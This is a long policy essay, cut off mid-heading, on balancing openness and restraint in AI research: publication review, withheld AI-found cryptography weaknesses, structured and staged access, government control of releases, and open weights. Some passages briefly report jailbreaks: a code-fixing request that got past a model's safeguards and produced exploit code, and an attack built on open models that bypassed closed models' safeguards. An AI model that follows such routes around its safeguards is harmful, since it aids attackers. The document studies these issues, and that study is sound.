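The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, calls for AI research to remain open to everyone, but also for limits on publication when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) asked why people disagree so much about how to balance openness with such limits. Some researchers value openness for its own sake and would reject any restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the others differ in their beliefs about the risks, whether restriction works, and what the field will need later.

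People who worry most about criminals will want more restriction than people who worry that a few rich laboratories and countries will control the technology. Some think another group will soon release the same result anyway, while others think even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise withholding results now, even fairly harmless ones.

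All three beliefs played a part in the GPT-2 dispute. Zelikman worried about fake public comments, Gokaslan wanted to show how easily others could copy the model, and Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind by talking about future systems. Evidence can settle some of this. For example, the field can measure how long others take to reproduce a withheld result. In 2019 it was reasonable to think that dangerous findings were a long way off, but that is much harder to believe now that AI models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

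Every release involves choosing what to share, when and with whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that few laboratories publish everything an outsider would need to copy their work easily, and that laboratories promote some papers much more than others. The field was therefore already selective, often for practical or commercial reasons, but Whittlestone and Ovadya did not think this justified further secrecy.

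Another proposal is to assess risks before the research begins, as ethics boards do for medical studies. This would avoid some arguments about publication by stopping some risky work before it produces results. But it is hard to do for AI, because so much of the research develops general abilities with many uses.

### Review by conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried a modest form of review in 2020. It required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible harms and benefits. The organisers received more than 9,000 papers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

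*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the impact statements that NeurIPS had required. The statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and how certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. NeurIPS had already replaced the requirement in 2021 with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects on society.

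The incentives were probably the main problem. Authors wrote the statement after finishing the work, when they wanted reviewers to accept it, so describing a serious danger could only hurt their chances. Many had also posted the paper online before the conference decided. A requirement like this may make researchers think about harm, but it is a poor way to keep a dangerous result from spreading.

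The Partnership on AI addressed some of these problems in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The report recommended that research leaders review possible consequences early in a project and praise staff who identify harms. It also recommended that researchers disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and make discussing them normal. It suggested that conferences and journals consider these consequences when they judge papers and set up a separate review for risky ones. It did not specify how dangerous a paper must be before someone should withhold it.

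Many researchers were willing to accept some review, at least in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or another leading conference, and 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. Supporting review in general is easier than accepting a delay to one's own paper, however. Respondents were also much more likely to insist on sharing a description of the methods than the trained model. The survey took place in autumn 2019, when GPT-2 was in the news, and fewer than one in five of the people invited took part.

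### Safety reasons and commercial ones

In a 2019 policy that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, Google said it generally tried to share its research but first reviewed it for potential abuse. The company considered how the risks compared with the benefits, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the harm. These questions resemble Shevlane and Dafoe's, since attackers are less likely to already have an unusual result.

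Commercial secrecy in AI research has grown. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that staff found it harder to publish work that could help competitors or make Google's models look bad.

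Anthropic gave a different reason in 2023, when it wrote that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. That concern is close to Bostrom's worry about the long run, but the policy also keeps useful techniques from competitors, so it is hard to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

A company's other decisions can help show whether it is withholding a result more out of concern about misuse or about competitors. A company worried about misuse has reason to show the result to trusted outsiders, help potential victims protect themselves, and publish once the danger has passed. One worried about competitors has reason to keep the result private until its own product is on sale. DeepMind's six-month delay looks more like an attempt to protect against competitors, while the cryptography cases of 2026 look more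 like attempts to prevent misuse.

### An attack on a scheme nobody was using

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break many of today's schemes. NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, was considering adopting it, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

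In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies of its research to the US government and industry. It then published a full paper with demonstration code and informed NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

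The case for publication was strong. Attackers had almost nothing to gain, because nobody relied on HAWK, and they might have found the weakness anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on a possible attack himself, thought only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later the same week, but Anthropic's announcement may have helped, so this is weaker evidence that others would have found the weakness than an earlier discovery would have been.

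Defenders gained a lot because NIST could stop considering HAWK, a scheme weaker than its designers had believed, and nobody had to replace any equipment. Larger keys would have made HAWK secure again, but too inefficient to compete with other schemes.

Publishing the code also let other people check the attack, which is especially useful in AI research because checking a result can take longer than discovering it. In the same release, Anthropic described an attack on a weakened version of a common cipher. The model found it in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK code had little use beyond checking because it worked only against the smallest version of the scheme (The Hacker News, 2026).

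The release did create one risk that had little to do with HAWK. Anthropic disclosed the cost of the work, some of its instructions to the model, and part of the model's reasoning about the cipher. Anyone with a similar model could learn from these details that this kind of search was worth trying. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard, and it would exist even if the attack were harmless.

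Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that could cause immediate harm. It wanted universities, governments and companies to work out an answer together, but a similar case arose within months.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had also urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

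Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. They had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. Anthropic had earlier disclosed the hours and cost of the HAWK work. Both companies were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

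The main difference from HAWK is that people were using the affected systems. NIST's newer standards, which use different mathematics, were already available as a replacement, but installing them everywhere would be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and were now aiming for the first half of 2027. If they had published an attack in December, attackers could have started work on it immediately, while most defenders would have needed much longer to respond.

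The best argument for what the companies did is probably that defenders needed the details less than in many other cases. An organisation can install a new standard without knowing how someone might attack the old one. By contrast, scientists who withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin made it harder for others to develop a treatment. If the weakness affects encryption as well as signatures, publishing the method could still do harm after everyone has moved to the new standards, because attackers may be able to read messages they recorded before the switch.

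The secret may not last long, however. Two companies found weaknesses of this kind within a few months, which suggests that others could too. Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). A laboratory with a comparable model would still have to look in the right place, but the government's announcement gave it a reason to look.

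If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding the weakness in any month, it has a 74% chance of staying secret for six months (0.95^6), which might be long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to protect themselves. It has only a 29% chance of staying secret for two years (0.95^24), and a hospital or small bank might need that long. If the monthly chance is 10%, those figures fall to 53% and 8%. Withholding the details is therefore most useful when defenders act quickly.

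Secrecy also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described how people's speculation grew increasingly dire in the absence of published details. Some feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

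In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worried that panic would lead organisations to rush upgrades, which costs more and can bring down important systems. He also described experts trying to work out the secret from clues such as which algorithms the NSA had told operators to avoid. This is a hard problem for the government because advice that helps defenders decide what to replace first also helps attackers decide where to search.

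### A third result that added to the confusion

Just before the government's announcement, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the new quantum-resistant standards, which it had shared privately with several cryptographers in November. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that *Nature* ran a story speculating about a possible breakthrough, and that a new group of respected cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then put up a website promising a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. Its statement was reassuring, because Anthropic's attack would take more computing than attacks that experts already knew about.

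Knodel thought that people should have waited for the facts, and that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate." Waiting worked for this research because the full papers and an outside assessment soon appeared. Asking for the same patience about the withheld weaknesses is harder because the companies have not promised to publish the details.

| | HAWK, July | New standards, November | Withheld weaknesses, December |
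|---|---|---|---|
| **Were people relying on it?** | No | Some, as organisations adopted the new standards | Yes |
| **Could attackers use the details?** | Hardly, with nothing to attack | Not in practice | Possibly |
| **Might they find it anyway?** | Probably | Possibly, but with little benefit | Possibly, within months or years |
| **What could defenders do?** | Drop the scheme | Continue the move to the new standards | Replace the old cryptography, slowly |
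| **Did defenders need the details?** | Yes, to judge the scheme | Yes, to judge the standards | Not to install a replacement, but they would help in setting priorities |
| **What did the public get?** | Paper and code | Papers and an outside assessment | A warning and general advice |

### Giving the details to vetted readers

Biologists have tried an arrangement between full publication and secrecy. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software for screening synthetic DNA orders often missed them. The Microsoft-led team worked with the software's makers to repair it before publishing in *Science*. The repaired software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

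The paper explained the problem and the repair, but the public version left out the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who they are and what they plan to do. More dangerous material requires stricter checks. This arrangement lets other scientists test the claims without making dangerous designs public.

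This should work best when only a few people need the details. DNA screening meets that condition, and cryptography partly does. Billions of people use encryption, but far fewer set standards or maintain the software everyone else installs. Some outside experts seem to know about the December findings, but Soghoian understood that they were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke publicly. Unlike the biologists, cryptographers had no published procedure for requesting the details from an independent body.

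Vetting has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's private sharing of GPT-2, namely favouritism and the risk of leaks. A leak would probably do more damage in the cryptography case, because one person could make the method public, and nobody could replace all the affected systems in time.

### Should companies judge their own secrecy?

Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories could use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. They proposed that established procedures and institutions govern decisions about what to withhold, so that outsiders have a reason to trust those decisions.

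The commercial motive looks fairly weak in the December case. The companies could hardly sell an attack on the internet's cryptography, and they had been working with the government for some time. But announcing a powerful secret discovery can advertise a company's models, as critics complained about GPT-2. Even an honest company may misjudge the danger, and fewer people can correct the error when the evidence is secret.

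Another answer is to let the government decide. According to the Reuters report *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* in The Jerusalem Post, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. The NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for the most sensitive work and to see important findings first. It also wanted to limit what commercial users could find with AI models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Altman said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when".

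A government has more reason than a company to consider the safety of the whole country, and it can warn the operators of important systems before the public hears anything. But the NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so a weakness that endangers the public may be useful to its spies. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian argued that the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies and the wider security establishment to take part in these decisions.

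Restricting the research itself is harder to defend than withholding one result. The companies employ people from many countries, and Wheatley reported that experts were concerned a clearance rule could stop foreign staff from continuing even their own work. Laboratories abroad could carry on. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued for more testing because it makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to support the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Someone can accept that argument and still want to keep a particular attack secret while people repair their systems.

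Independent experts are a third possibility. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has shown that outsiders can assess an AI company's findings and explain them to the public. A similar panel could examine withheld results if its members could see the details and were free to disagree publicly with the companies and the government about whether secrecy was still necessary. The panel would still have to trust the companies and the government to reveal everything relevant.

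Such a panel would also need to reconsider its decisions. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. That would be too short for the December weaknesses, because nobody can replace so much cryptography in three months. But Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing their methods or for reviewing the decision to withhold them. A review every six months would let the panel weigh the number of systems still exposed against the chance that somebody else had found the weakness.

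## How did staged release lead to controlled access to models?

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as a service, so that it could monitor how people used the model, refuse some users and withdraw access. By 2026, companies were also choosing which users got access first, often people who defend computer systems, and the US government had begun to influence that choice.

### From model size to audience

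OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, mainly by publishing successively larger versions of the model. It staged GPT-3's release by limiting who could use the model at first. It kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers and in June 2020 opened a trial for selected users, including Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. They used the model through an API, an interface that lets one organisation's software send requests to another's.

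OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few besides large companies could have used the weights, while a small business could use the service. Nobody could predict all the uses of GPT-3, and OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were published, so it thought it safer to start with a few users and add more later. All three reasons favoured the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much safety mattered.

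Before a company could launch a product built on GPT-3, it had to pass an OpenAI review of who would use the product, how risky it was and how the company would deal with misuse. OpenAI was more wary of tools that could produce unlimited text on any subject than of tools with length limits or a person checking the output. After the launch, it could cut off anyone who used the model for spam, harassment or faked public support, and it could correct a fault for every user at once. With a downloaded model, each owner has to install the correction, and a spammer has no reason to do so.

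Others took much longer to match GPT-3 than GPT-2. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the original. Openly published models like GPT-3 arrived more than two years after it, according to *Publication decisions for large language models*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since the largest GPT-3 model had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The paid service may also have slowed copying, since some people had copied GPT-2 because they could not get access to it, and paying customers had less reason to copy GPT-3.

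### Using a model without possessing it

Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework compares what attackers and defenders can do with a finding. Researchers can choose what to release but can't control how people then use it. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) looked for a way around that limit. He pointed out that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them a copy of the weights.

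Releasing only part of the information works well for facts. For example, a government can say how many warheads it has and keep other details secret. Partial release works badly for technical know-how, because people who know enough to use a technology well usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had this problem in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often wrote offensive text. They published the model without the final code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but people who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

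Structured access relies on controls over how people use a model and whether they can copy or modify it. Suppose a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data or turn away users who want the model for diagnosis. Neither measure does much if people can get the weights, because they can retrain the model or pass it to someone the developer refused. Shevlane compared structured access to laboratories that make DNA to order, which can screen each order because customers receive the DNA and not the machine that makes it.

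For this reason he did not count GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. With GPT-3, a company that wanted a chatbot to answer only mathematics questions could try to do this by putting a few sample exchanges before each user's question. Some would answer a mathematics question, and another would politely refuse a question about politics. OpenAI could see those examples and check that the chatbot stayed as narrow as the company had promised.

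Shevlane did not put numbers on the benefit, but the invented example used earlier to illustrate the 2020 framework can show its size. In that example, publication raised the number of capable attackers from 8.3 to 54.75, and a defence had to stop about 85% of attacks to make up for it. Now suppose the developer offers a service that helps defenders just as much but turns away a share *b* of the 46.45 additional attackers. The defence must then stop a share *d* of attacks, where

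*d > 1 − 8.3 / (8.3 + 46.45 × (1 − b))*

If the developer turns away 90% of attackers, the threshold falls from 85% to 36%, but turning away half lowers it only to 74%. The developer therefore has to be good at recognising attackers, which is difficult when an attacker and a defender make the same request. The benefit also disappears if the people turned away can download an equally good model.

Developers can try to build similar controls into a model that runs on the user's own machine. One method makes the model fail if anyone slightly changes its weights, and another makes it work properly only with a secret key. Shevlane called this "an uphill struggle" but thought it worth pursuing for products such as self-driving cars, which cannot depend on an internet connection.

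### Who holds the power?

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies control over everyone else's use of AI. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others use it. If "democratising" AI means that users decide together what it may do, publication can make that harder, because nobody can enforce their decisions. He also doubted that wide availability makes power more equal. For example, anyone can buy handcuffs, but only the police have the legal authority to arrest people with them. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using worker-surveillance software on the boss.

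Shevlane's argument about collective decisions helps only if users or their representatives take part in them. A company that runs a service by its own rules gives users neither freedom nor a say in the rules. Shevlane accepted this, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also proposed a shared hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. University groups that cannot afford to run their own service could use the hub too. His handcuffs example shows that open access may fail to spread power, but so may restricted access.

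### Solaiman's scale of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) put the release options on a scale with six levels. Solaiman had been lead author on OpenAI's final GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
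| Hosted | A website or app for simple requests | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | Access for their own software, sometimes including fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 volunteers and researchers |

Structured access fits the hosted and API levels best. Further down the table, it is easier for outsiders to study a model but harder for anyone to control its risks. Staged release does not fit the table neatly because it describes how access changes over time, and GPT-2 is now downloadable.

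Solaiman treated who gets access as a separate question. A developer can open a service or a download to everyone or only to selected people, but restricting downloads is unreliable because recipients can share the files. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service ahead of a planned release of the weights, and somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

She found that developers had more often restricted access to language models since the staged release of GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly open or nearly so, while large companies kept their more powerful ones closed. GPT-2 may have set an example, but many large companies with products to sell also entered the field in those years.

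### What researchers lose

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later, but those who use it through a service can do only what the developer allows, and the developer may change or retire the model before anyone has checked their results. By September 2020 OpenAI's academic programme for GPT-3 had tens of thousands of applicants and room for very few. By giving priority to work on fairness and representation, OpenAI was choosing research topics as well as researchers.

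Meta used this problem to justify sharing OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, more widely with researchers. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness*, Meta said that a much broader part of the AI community needed access in order to do reproducible research.

A service can give researchers some of the access they lose when they can't download a model. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a program for examining the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could also get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help people copy the model. But the developer would still decide whom to trust, including whether to give its critics access.

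Stanford University's 2021 report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products, proposed an independent board for staged releases. Two years later Solaiman still found no body that set standards for release. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended standard procedures for giving academics access, and suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that supplies researchers with computing power, could set them. It also warned that access programmes could entrench inequalities between universities. In 2026 AI companies still ran the most important programmes themselves.

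### Defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside organisations as launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

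The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its figures show that flaws were found faster than they were fixed.

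| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Of those assessed, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those assessed, flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Of those reported, flaws that the projects had patched | 75 |

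Some of the 530 had not gone through the assessment because the projects asked to see reports directly. Other projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave a larger count of 1,596 reported flaws, of which the projects had patched only 97.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found the lack of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. It also pointed out that projects normally get 90 days to respond, and only about half that time had passed since the launch. These reasons explain the low number of patches in May but don't give outsiders a way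 to check the rest of the data.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, could join the programme from June if they met its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a single major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so even the larger programme reached about one in a thousand of them at best. The others benefited only when a partner repaired software they used.

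On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic has kept this division. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November version as open to vetted security teams and biology researchers. By default, they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Restricted access to the riskiest abilities has therefore become a lasting arrangement, not just a stage before general release.

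Google's restriction was much shorter. On 28 October it gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It said it wanted to collect feedback and improve the model's safeguards. On 10 November, 13 days later, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic had found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the defenders had time to find flaws but not to fix many of them. A delay that short is more useful for testing safeguards than for patching.

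### Governments enter the decision

In 2022 Shevlane imagined governments setting standards for access. Four years later the US government began to take part in release decisions, but with few public rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order disclaims any power to require a licence.

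Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The withdrawal was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this routinely, which shows how hard it is to control use by looking at the request. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several much weaker ones. If so,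 withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers.

The government objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the model had led to the controls and damaged trust.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CyberScoop expected this to make the model harder to use for defence. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards.

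The government could do this because Anthropic still held the weights. If people had downloaded Fable 5, an order to the company would not have removed their copies. In 2020, OpenAI had presented the ability to withdraw a model as a safety feature. That ability also lets a government have a model withdrawn, for good reasons or bad. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear and transparent process set out in law.

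OpenAI also accepted limits under pressure from the administration. On 26 June, it confirmed that only organisations vetted by the government would get GPT-5.6 at first. It said that this process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

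Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. Export controls gave the government a way to stop a release without such a system, which may be why companies treat a voluntary process as more than a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with other governments.

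The European Union has set out its powers in a public law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can read these rules before it releases a model, which Anthropic could not do in June.

### Publishing the plans but not the model

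Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans even where he feared openness about the technology. A company can follow that advice while keeping its weights private, and some American states have made part of it compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and reduce serious risks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns.

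New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A comparable Illinois law starts at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

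These laws give competitors little technical help, so they largely avoid Bostrom's worry about a closer race. They also help outsiders hold companies accountable. If a framework promises a test before release, employees, auditors and regulators can ask whether the company ran it. But companies write their own frameworks, and a vague promise is easy to keep, so the Illinois audits could matter more than publication. Incident reports have a similar weakness if nobody can investigate them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wanted mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents, because companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient.

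Some of the state rules may not stay in force. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress were discussing a draft law that would temporarily override some state AI laws in favour of a national framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

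## Should the weights of capable models be public?

Publishing a model's weights is reasonable if the model adds little to the harm people can already do and the total harm is still tolerable. Most open-weight models so far have probably met both conditions, though this is becoming doubtful for hacking. Public weights also make it harder for a leading laboratory to pause, as Bostrom's argument implies, but they are only one of several reasons the AI race is so close.

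### Why weights are a special case

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once they are public, or make anyone install a corrected version. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people usually want updates to ordinary software because the updates protect them. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old copy.

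Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards, and Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this. They also cited an attack that researchers developed on two open models and then used to get past the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Publishing one company's weights can therefore help attackers get past the safeguards of another company's closed model.

Access to the weights matters most to people who could not afford to train the model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. At that rate, even $1.7 million would pay for running the model continuously for 48 years.

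The biggest open models now need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 40 times as many as the Llama model. If its memory needs grew in proportion, it would take about 65 of the same chips and cost about $130 an hour to run, though compression can reduce this. Most hobbyists would not pay that much, but a criminal gang might. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models within a year.

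### What people gain from open weights

A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists this among the main benefits. Users can also adapt the model more freely, for example to a language large developers neglect.

Scientists can look inside an open-weight model and keep using it for as long as they need. Some also need models without safety filters, as one group did to simulate human behaviour, including abusive posts.

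Kapoor and colleagues also thought it unhealthy for a few companies to decide alone what models may do. A practical reason not to depend on those companies emerged in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and all its customers lost the model at once. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

*The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) gives some smaller examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf using a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it also reported that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for the training data. Researchers may need that recipe to find out where a model's biases come from.

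Open weights may increase competition less than their supporters hope. They let more companies build products, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open weights would reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

### Getting the benefits in other ways

Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They based this expectation partly on Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

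They therefore looked for ways to provide the benefits of openness with less risk. Besides deeper access for vetted researchers, which Shevlane had also proposed, they suggested letting selected groups download the model and paying people who report dangerous behaviour. A developer could also offer the model through a service and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Having to keep adding safeguards would be a strong warning against publication, because users could remove all of them from a downloaded copy.

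These alternatives also have problems, several of which Seger and colleagues acknowledged. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and they leaked a week later. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a friendly one. The alternatives also suit researchers better than ordinary users. A research service does not help a hospital that must keep its records on its own machines, and it does not protect customers if the developer withdraws the model.

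### Marginal risk

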